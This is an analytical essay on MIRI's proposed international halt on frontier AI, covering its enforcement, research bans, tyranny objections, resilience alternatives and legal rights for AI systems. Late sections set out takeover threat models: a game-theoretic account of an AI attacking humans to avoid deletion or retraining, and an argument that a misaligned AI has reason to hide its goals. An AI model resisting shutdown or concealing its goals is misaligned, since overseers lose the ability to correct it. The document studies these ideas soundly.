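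The most serious problem is that the halt is weakest against the two governments in charge of it, the United States and China, which are also the states best able to break it. A country that suspects a secret project in another can request a challenge inspection, which the host must allow within 24 hours of the council's call. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Under the treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a majority could order one. MIRI's version relies instead on the two countries spying on each other, and all members promise not to interfere with the spying. That may be as much as either government would accept.

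### What ordinary users would keep

Most people could continue to use existing AI services and their home computers. Models that people have already downloaded would stay in circulation, because nobody could realistically recall them. Users would lose the benefits of later models, perhaps including better medical care, although the agreement would permit specialised medical AI.

This relatively light treatment of users rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that running the models of that time did not clearly bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if it did, governments would also have to control how people use finished models, which would take "more invasive measures".

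That judgement looks less secure now. Anthropic is already trialling a delay before a new model may help to build its successor, and Amodei's fear of a hijacked internet concerns what AI agents do after training. Yet MIRI kept the same thresholds in May 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still call the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today" in the July conference version of their paper. If Amodei is right, a halt starting now would have to restrict users as well as developers.

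### Limits on research

Capping computing power alone would gain only a few years, because researchers keep learning to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report its training. A single discovery can also reduce the amount suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about two years' worth of progress.

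Eventually, home computers would be powerful enough to train a dangerous system. The authors doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose restricting research. In Bostrom's terms, this would keep AI from becoming like "easy nukes" by controlling a small group of specialists instead of watching everyone.

The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI far more capable or far cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered machines, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. An office of the technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members would have to prevent anyone from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. A graduate student who found a much more efficient training method might therefore be unable to tell anyone except the authorities.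 Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Each country would set its own penalties, which the authors say may have to be severe. They cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

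American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. They could also track where these people work and place auditors inside former AI companies. It is hard to say how many people this would affect. The proposal estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and the main hardware companies employ around a million. The proposal also acknowledges that, even with these measures, a few people with ordinary computers could quietly pursue a different approach to AI.

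In the United States, the ban might also be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is the "born secret" rule, under which certain nuclear information is secret even if a private citizen discovers it. The Supreme Court never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works.

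The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would go further, restricting any improvement in the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Officials could also monitor researchers' "whereabouts". MIRI's November text drops this monitoring and covers only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make it harder to check that members are keeping the agreement. This narrower wording is also vaguer, because an official has to judge what counts as material, though researchers could ask for a ruling in advance.

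### States that do not sign

A country outside the agreement could not expect to buy AI chips or the machines that make them from any member. MIRI argues in a post that few countries could manage without them. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. Chips also wear out, so a country that could not replace them would gradually lose its computing capacity.

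Members could also refuse to import AI services from a country that has not signed. If that country joined, they would offer it technical help and access to monitored computing power. Under MIRI's proposal, researchers could not escape the rules by emigrating, because they would risk arrest even for forbidden work done in a country outside the agreement.

If pressure failed, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its hardware or bomb it. Any member could act alone on "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence or about to start. The draft also assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the model is for. Members could therefore target a state for training an oversized translation system.

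The draft limits the use of force, which must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must come after sanctions and diplomacy. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has ended. It may not annex territory or change the regime. It must also minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Members agree not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. A country that never signed has not promised this, which is one reason to worry that enforcement could start a war. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

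The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway. They say even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence, so their proposed agreement would have to work better than the treaty has. The concentration of the chip industry might make that possible, at least until other countries learn to make advanced chips.

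A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and would therefore lose its AI industry. After withdrawing, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the agreement, but call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines of communication, warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems. They would test ways to verify limits before adopting the binding agreement and persuading other countries to join.

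The sketch has no dates and no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. A slow start also conflicts with the authors' warning that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, as chips spread and training methods improve. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty advises against beginning with smaller steps for much the same reason.

The plan for ending the halt is even less detailed. When MIRI released the paper, it said the halt "could mean decades". The paper suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring, and leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The agreement itself contains none of these conditions and has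 no end date. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but changing the text would require the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an end to the halt.

If the halt had a fixed end date, the race could resume before anyone had solved alignment. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some people hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while stronger ones may themselves be misaligned. The halt could also slow this research, because researchers would have to build their record of success on old or small models unless officials granted exemptions.

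### Conceded costs and missing safeguards

The authors admit that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. It would also create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", because a government could misuse its power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers.

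Scher and colleagues nevertheless think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than a halt does. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that if the system obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. But those people would gain this power only if alignment succeeded, and the case for the halt begins with the claim that it probably won't. The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the more she should expect the present course to end in extinction instead of dictatorship. The risk of extinction is still a strong reason for a halt, but expecting extinction instead of dictatorship weakens the claim that a halt would make tyranny less likely. AI well short of superintelligence could also help a dictator, as they point out, but the halt would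 leave today's models in use.

The paper offers little protection against abuse. It briefly suggests shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency, but does not work out how these would restrain a government at home. Only states can use the procedure for settling disputes. A researcher whose work the authorities forbid could ask them to change the rule, but the draft gives her no court to appeal to. Her own government may supervise her interviews with foreign officials, which does not protect her if that government is abusing its powers.

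Whistleblowers would get asylum and protection from retaliation, but mainly for exposing hidden chips, forbidden training and other breaches of the agreement. An official who revealed that his government was using the register of chip owners to harass dissidents might not qualify. MIRI promised to write about the threat of authoritarianism under the agreement, but its May 2026 summary does not discuss it. Independent national courts could provide some of the missing protection, but the draft leaves that to each country, and China, one of the two countries that would run the agreement, is a one-party state.

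## The objection that strict controls could lead to permanent tyranny

The MIRI researchers who drafted the halt admit that a government could abuse it, but they count this as one drawback among several. Some critics think this risk is reason enough to reject the plan. They fear permanent tyranny, an oppressive regime so secure that nobody can remove it. As with AI takeover, people could not undo the mistake.

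### Why a delay might not be harmless

People who want to slow AI down often describe a choice between continuing at the present speed, with a large risk of human extinction, and waiting a few decades to be much safer. If civilisation could last for millions of years, a few decades of delay would be a tiny loss, so the choice looks easy.

Critics of strict controls on compute reply that the case for delay leaves out how governments would enforce it. Whoever controlled access to the world's computing power would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on computing. They might use that power to stay in office permanently. A president could, for example, tell the agency enforcing the controls to hold up an opposition newspaper's computing contracts for a "safety review". The delay would then carry its own risk of irreversible disaster, which has to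 be counted against it along with the lost time.

The critics also think this is a bad moment to create such powers. Courts, legislatures and a free press normally restrain a leader who abuses a new power, but in many countries they have become weaker. Even a careful government that set up the controls would have to hand them to whoever won the next election.

Someone who holds this objection can still support milder measures, such as export controls or rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are, because the danger grows with the severity of the control. Some critics suspect that the strictest proposals would add more risk than they remove, but they give no estimate. They also distrust drastic action based on confident predictions of doom, since many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one of those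 predictions had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

### Power that AI may concentrate anyway

Even without new laws, AI may shift power towards large organisations, because few can afford to train a leading model. AI systems may also be much easier to control than people. Unlike an employer with staff, an owner can test thousands of instructions on a model without the model detecting it, choose everything it learns from, and alter its internal workings directly.

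A government that could buy obedient AI would need fewer human officials, who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. It could also have AI read almost everyone's messages and pick out dissidents. People who made this argument when GPT-4 was the leading model thought that AI was probably already good enough to do this, and that collecting all the messages was the harder part.

On this view, regulation can either reduce or increase the concentration of power. A pause would let smaller companies catch up if it bound all the leading ones equally, but if it bound only half of them, the other half would pull further ahead. Slower progress in chips might also help by reducing the advantage of whoever can buy the most.

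The most worrying design is a panel that must approve each new use of AI and may refuse on vague grounds, such as that the use is not "appropriate". It could veto almost anything, so politicians would fight to control it. The panel would also have a reason never to agree that anyone had solved alignment, because it would then lose its purpose. If the US government had gained the power to disconnect any computer from ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, few people would have minded at the time. Today the same power would be a tool for mass censorship.

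A better law would limit officials to specific safety concerns, tie their decisions to measurable criteria and give applicants a right of appeal. It would also forbid the government from using AI for mass censorship and keep officials and the rich from having far better AI than everyone else for long. MIRI's draft does badly by these standards because either inspector could refuse a medium-sized training run for any reason. A law would also do badly if it kept a powerful model from the public but let the company that built it and the security services use it freely.

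The argument assumes that AI will do what its owners want, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that this assumption is far from safe. If AI proves easy to control, tyranny becomes a greater danger and AI takeover a smaller one. But if AI is hard to control, a dictator who replaces his officials with it may lose power to it.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines what could make a tyranny last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Following the historian Richard Pipes, he describes a totalitarian regime as one with an all-embracing official ideology and a single ruling party under a leader. It uses police terror, controls communications and the armed forces, and runs the economy from the centre. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did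 not last very long. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or just lucky.

He thinks it was mostly luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death. It softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting such suffering, not because their people could bear no more. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev's modest reforms grew beyond his control and ended the Soviet Union.

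Caplan's explanation is that these leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials, who had the most contact with foreigners, lost faith in their own system. A regime could try to prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then learn nothing from abroad and fall behind until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk.

A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. The legal scholar Ilya Somin similarly argues on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that a global regime would have no rival government to overthrow it or set an example of freedom. Caplan adds that a world divided among a few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable.

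The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as a single observation.

Caplan argues that better surveillance would help a regime find dissidents but would probably not make it last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the greater threat to such a regime comes from secret doubters inside the party, one of whom may become leader. More than surveillance, he therefore worries about technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

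Advanced AI might also help a tyranny outlast its founder. A system that kept enforcing the founder's wishes after his death would never become curious about life abroad, as a human successor might. This is a reason to support a halt to AI development, provided that the halt binds governments as well as companies.

Caplan most wants to avoid world government, and MIRI's proposal would leave every country in place. But he describes how a narrower agreement might grow. In his example, countries sign a broad environmental treaty, use economic pressure to make others join, and create an agency to run it. Since environmental rules affect most of the economy, the agency ends up directing much of what governments used to decide. MIRI's draft already includes a treaty, economic pressure on other countries to join, and an enforcement body. A halt might also make isolation less of a disadvantage for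 a dictatorship, since free countries could no longer outgrow it through better AI, though they could still do so in other ways.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan fears that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more, and he estimates the probability.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None: his overall estimate | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
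| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He admits that these are guesses, and they are hard to reconcile. He says world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If he means that this is more likely than not, and that only one country would remain, the 25 per cent figure alone implies an overall risk above 12 per cent, not 5. He may have a looser union in mind.

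Other guesses vary widely. Somin thinks that even if a world government were established, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to estimate the risk at below 1 per cent. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then suppress every rival, all resistance and any social change, which 80,000 Hours considers very hard.

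Caplan's figures give a rough sense of scale. If a halt made a single world state ten percentage points more likely, in a world where the number of countries would otherwise have stayed the same, the risk of lasting totalitarianism would rise by about 2.5 percentage points. That would be a serious increase, but if the halt also cut the risk of AI takeover by five points, it would still lower the total risk of disaster.

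Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he doubts that humanity is often in that position. He writes that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century frequently became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged "total war" on it frequently starved. His worst case is that "overblown doomsday worries" lead people to create a world government that later turns totalitarian.

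The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether the worries are overblown. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that of all the threats in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 10 per cent could accept his whole account of tyranny and still support a halt.

Tyranny could also make AI takeover more likely. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of Hitler's plan to invade. An AI safety agency in such a state might not dare to tell the leader that his favourite project was dangerous. But Caplan also thinks these regimes are in some ways better equipped to deal with a disaster once they take it seriously.

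Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect the world better against a totalitarian one than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger was what it might become. Bostrom also suggested that a country with an AI breakthrough might subjugate the rest. Caplan thought that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

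### Peter Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, expresses a similar fear in religious terms. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and took them to Rome and Nashville in 2026. He and Sam Wolfe also wrote an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", for the August/September 2026 issue of the religious journal First Things.

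Thiel made the political argument most clearly in an interview with the Hoover Institution in October 2024. In the early twentieth century, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson each wrote a story about a charismatic man who comes to rule the world. In Thiel's view, neither writer explains why people would submit. He thinks nuclear weapons supplied the missing explanation, because once people feared the end of the world, a ruler could offer to prevent it in return for total power. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel has since contrasted this figure, a self-described protector who promises an end to technological risk, with the stereotypical mad scientist.

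Thiel argues that a state determined to stop anyone from programming dangerous AI would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Nobody outside it could check its power, and its citizens would have nowhere else to go. He compares such a state to "East Germany with no escape". The monitoring might also fail, and the world would then suffer an AI disaster after already living under tyranny.

Thiel says people should worry about both dangers, but much more about a world state, because no one else worries about it. That neglect is a reason to study the danger, but little evidence of how likely it is. He also expects a society without growth to become more authoritarian, because people could gain only at each other's expense. But a halt on frontier AI would leave existing models and all other technology in use, so growth could continue. Thiel sees little progress outside AI, but he has also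 compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s. If that comparison is right, both takeover and a halt would matter less than most people in this debate believe.

Thiel is less careful in his lectures. In recordings described in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who he says want a world government "to stop science". This is unfair to at least two of them, since Bostrom rejects a general stop to technology and Yudkowsky's draft treaty restricts only AI.

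Thiel describes the United States as the most likely source of both a world state and resistance to one. He does not claim that a strong nation state is a safe alternative. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he reasons that a power too weak to become the Antichrist is probably too weak to hold it back. In secular terms, any country strong enough to prevent a world government could become one.

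None of this requires belief in the Antichrist. The theology adds the idea that a promise of safety is a warning sign, which Thiel takes from a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians where people speak of "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. Readers more often take the verse as a warning against complacency, which would apply just as well to people who insist that AI is harmless. A promise of safety is also nearly useless as evidence of political tyranny, because honest officials such as fire inspectors promise safety too.

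Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reads the First Things essay as an attack on technology and climate regulators. The long extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) are about Pope Benedict XVI's fear of the Antichrist and the theologian Hans Küng's hope for a shared world ethic, and relate only indirectly to AI rules.

Lichtenberg also points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who might regulate Thiel. Palantir benefits from light oversight, and Causeur's *L'Antéchrist, c'est les autres* says Thiel is still an investor in OpenAI. These interests are a good reason to check his claims, but they don't make the claims false, and Lichtenberg allows that Thiel may be sincere. Caplan made much the same political argument in 2008, when there was little AI industry to protect.

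Two other criticisms are stronger. The UnPopulist complains that Thiel's technology helps to build the surveillance state he warns about. If his fear is justified, it counts against selling those tools as well as against regulating AI. Lichtenberg's other complaint is that nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with people they regard as servants of the Antichrist. Those details, such as whether a developer can appeal to a court, could determine whether a control is dangerous.

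Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a tyrant would stop technology that increases his power. Caplan's chapter suggests he might do so because a ruler with no rivals has little to gain from change and might be safest avoiding it altogether. But he might instead ban advanced AI for everyone else and keep the best systems for himself.

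### The argument in steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but their arguments can be combined as follows.

1. Stopping dangerous AI by law would take strict control of computing, and probably of research or use as well. This is an empirical claim about technology.
2. The people in charge of the controls would gain power over much more than AI. This is also empirical, and depends on how the law is written and how far the economy relies on AI chips.
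3. That power would make tyranny more likely than it would be without the controls. This is an empirical claim about politics, and very hard to test in advance.
4. International enforcement would weaken the foreign competition that has helped to end past tyrannies. This is empirical too, with few historical cases to go on.
5. The added risk of permanent tyranny outweighs the reduction in the risk of AI takeover. The size of each risk is an empirical matter, but how bad each outcome would be is a question of values.

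If all five claims are true, governments should reject the strictest controls. Critics often support the claim about tyranny by showing that officials could abuse a control agency, but this is not enough, because uncontrolled AI might concentrate power even more. The claim about foreign competition is separate, and a country that enforced strict controls only within its borders would leave its rivals free to set an example.

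### Whether controlling AI means controlling people

Defenders of a halt reply that banning one activity is very different from controlling a society. Most countries forbid private citizens to make nerve gas, and they are not generally considered totalitarian for doing so. An agency that limited AI training would have no official ideology or ruling party, and it could leave home computers alone, as MIRI's draft does.

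Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who makes a similar argument about biological weapons. Wright says international inspectors might search someone's freezer for anthrax in the unlikely event that evidence suggested it was there, and he asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers or over their lives. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking" because Wright assumes that the world government would go no further than searching freezers.

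Critics also answer that AI chips, unlike uranium, have many ordinary uses. The same data centre might train a model, help to design a drug and run a newspaper's website. To find out whether a customer is training a forbidden model, an inspector has to learn something about what the customer is doing. The critics know of no technical method that would reveal the dangerous work while keeping nearly everything else private.

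The chips do have many uses, but the power an agency gained by controlling them would depend on the rules. An agency that could only stop training runs above a published size would have little power over an opposition party, but one that had to approve every customer of a large data centre could deny the party access. Exempting home computers from such a rule would not help much, because most people use AI that runs in someone else's data centre.

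An agency also wouldn't need its own police or ideology to be dangerous, because it would belong to a government that already has police and an army. A leader with authoritarian aims could add control of computing to his existing powers. The defenders' reply is therefore most convincing in countries with strong courts and a free press, where tyranny was already least likely.

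## Proposals that rely less on coercion

People who fear both AI takeover and the agencies that would prevent it can look for protection that puts less power in anyone's hands. One option is resilience, or reducing harm by strengthening defences and recovery instead of restricting who may have a technology. Another is to give AI systems legal rights, so that they gain more by cooperating with people than by fighting them.

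### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, gradually and under human control. In slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Before a new capability affects the economy, someone has to build a product around it, companies have to reorganise their work, and everyone involved has to deal with regulation.

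They present this as the median outcome and don't give probabilities for other outcomes. This limits what the forecast can prove, because people can fear AI takeover without thinking it is the most likely outcome.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues mainly against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. The essay considers nonproliferation infeasible and likely to backfire, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the same title. A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives fuller reasons. It argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a bottleneck.

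They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government might end up deciding what companies and researchers may publish, and then do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

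MIRI's researchers would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. That is true mainly of training, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against containing existing capabilities than against halting new ones. They add that if cheaper training ever made the restrictions ineffective, the damage would be worse in a society that had neglected its other defences. They also challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. MIRI has answered with numerical limits but also with bans on research, which partly confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's fear about how far restrictions would go.

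Two American cases show why they distrust early restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the export rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But neither case involved a danger on the scale of AI takeover.

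Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every restriction. They call a measure more "extraordinary" if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They regard export controls on chips as modest. They also think voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. An international halt would have the first two features but could avoid the third if legislatures approved it.

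The essay favours research on how AI causes harm in practice, systems for monitoring those harms, and support for democratic institutions. Against biological attacks, it recommends better screening of orders for synthetic biology and closer tracking of dangerous materials. It also recommends having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences. A law that forced suppliers to screen orders would still be coercive, but it would affect few people and would also stop attackers who used no AI. The essay does not oppose AI law in general. A review on Jotwell, a site for legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

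### What resilience looks like in software

Software security is their main example. The internet made it possible to release worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, but governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Developers improved browsers and operating systems, got better at distributing fixes, and paid bounties to outsiders who reported flaws. They also used fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person can match. Attackers can download them for free, but they helped defenders more because developers had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

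The cyberdefence industry paid for most of these tools. Schools and hospitals have much less to spend on security, so Narayanan and Kapoor want bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. They also want AI-assisted "red teams" to work for hospitals, power grids and small government offices, attacking their systems to find weak points. Governments would have to provide much of the money.

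Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in the software that runs a hospital's scanners. The manufacturer writes a fix within a week, perhaps also with AI. But the hospital cannot take its scanners out of use to install the fix until next month, and attackers can learn from the published fix where the flaw is. Until then, anyone with a capable model might break in. Good backups would help the hospital recover but would not stop the attack. The fix also would not stop an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password.

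The idea that AI spreads slowly applies less to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker, unlike a business, need not reorganise anything before using a new capability. Defenders often have to reorganise first, so the slow adoption that protects jobs would also leave hospitals exposed to attack. The faster AI improves, the more serious this delay becomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience. Building it would take legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can impose a restriction alone. They think this makes restrictions tempting, but they would rather repair ordinary policymaking. If that takes ten years, however, the danger may arrive before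 the defences are ready.

### Buterin's defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants inventors to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he considers superintelligence a special danger. In *d/acc* (short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), Buterin (2025) warns that superintelligence could bring doom or irreversible human disempowerment if people build it the wrong way.

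"Differential" refers to speeding up defence relative to attack, which Bostrom also favours. Unlike Bostrom, Buterin also demands decentralisation, which counts against defences that give somebody central control. An air filter in a classroom protects children from an engineered virus whoever governs the country, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would also be useful to a dictator. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), the programme entry for a conference discussion with Buterin, lists biological defence, physical resilience and "public epistemics" (roughly, tools that help people work out what is true) among the relevant fields.

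Private investors may pay for some of this. 80,000 Hours says that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, has created a programme inspired by Buterin's ideas. But Buterin doubts that the profit motive will reliably produce the right inventions. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that his plan needs people to keep building only what meets its criteria, and to keep admiring others who do, perhaps for centuries. Incentives often shape a culture, and a company that could earn more from attack tools than from air filters would have a reason to drop the criteria.

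Buterin's decentralised programme also includes coercive measures. According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, the same post proposes legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and a global "soft pause" that would work through industrial-scale hardware. The pause is a centralised measure held in reserve, and to enforce it someone would probably need to know where the large chip clusters are.

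### Why people and AI systems might fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that some AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's. They say that a ban on such systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they see many political and practical barriers. They ask what the law could do if the systems appeared anyway. They focus mainly on systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating human control but cannot be sure of winning.

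Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The first AI cannot pursue its goals after it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would support the owner, so the AI also has a reason to disable them. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

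Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with illustrative scores. In the game, an "attack" by humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have other goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true of humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

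Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A legal right against deletion might help a little. Suppose humans still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough that the AI got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AI would then be better off obeying than attacking, and humans would be better off continuing to use it than leaving it alone.

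But this solution depends on the numbers. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave it alone, and it would attack. The AI would also have little reason to trust such a right, since everything it gained would come at humans' expense and they might take it back.

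### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, because no court would remain after a takeover. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Both sides would gain, and they could keep trading.

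In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a one-sided attack. This calculation ignores discounting, the practice of counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. If each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including discounting would in general just require more trades. With thousands of trades a day, the discount from one trade to the next could be far smaller. But an impatient AI, or one that expected humans to cancel its rights soon, might still prefer to attack.

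Trade does not remove the fear of being second to strike, either, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, but think that a law granting the rights would help to build trust by signalling that humans meant to cooperate. They also point to evidence that trade promotes peace. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This result is encouraging, but it may not extend to trade between humans and AIs, because the experiment involved only people, who have much the same needs and abilities as one another.

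A state could fine an AI that owned property, because the AI would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring such AIs to report how they use computing power, and forbidding them to buy weapons or political influence or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. The AIs would also have no broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. People would face some coercion too, because companies would lose the power to delete systems they had paid to build, or to use them as they pleased.

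### Freedom for AI, and whether people can wrong it

Matthew Barnett (2024) recommended the first version of the paper in a post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, saying it matched many of his own thoughts. He similarly argues for giving AI agents legal freedom if they ask for it. He argues that an AI that expects its owner to delete it for having the wrong goals has good reason to hide them, but might pursue them openly if it could own property and trade.

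Barnett gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, it would do better to buy paperclips than to steal them, since the authorities might catch it stealing and shut it down. Barnett would also keep some controls. If AI turned out to be easy to align, he thinks people would lose little by granting the rights, because AI systems that cared about people could give their earnings to them.

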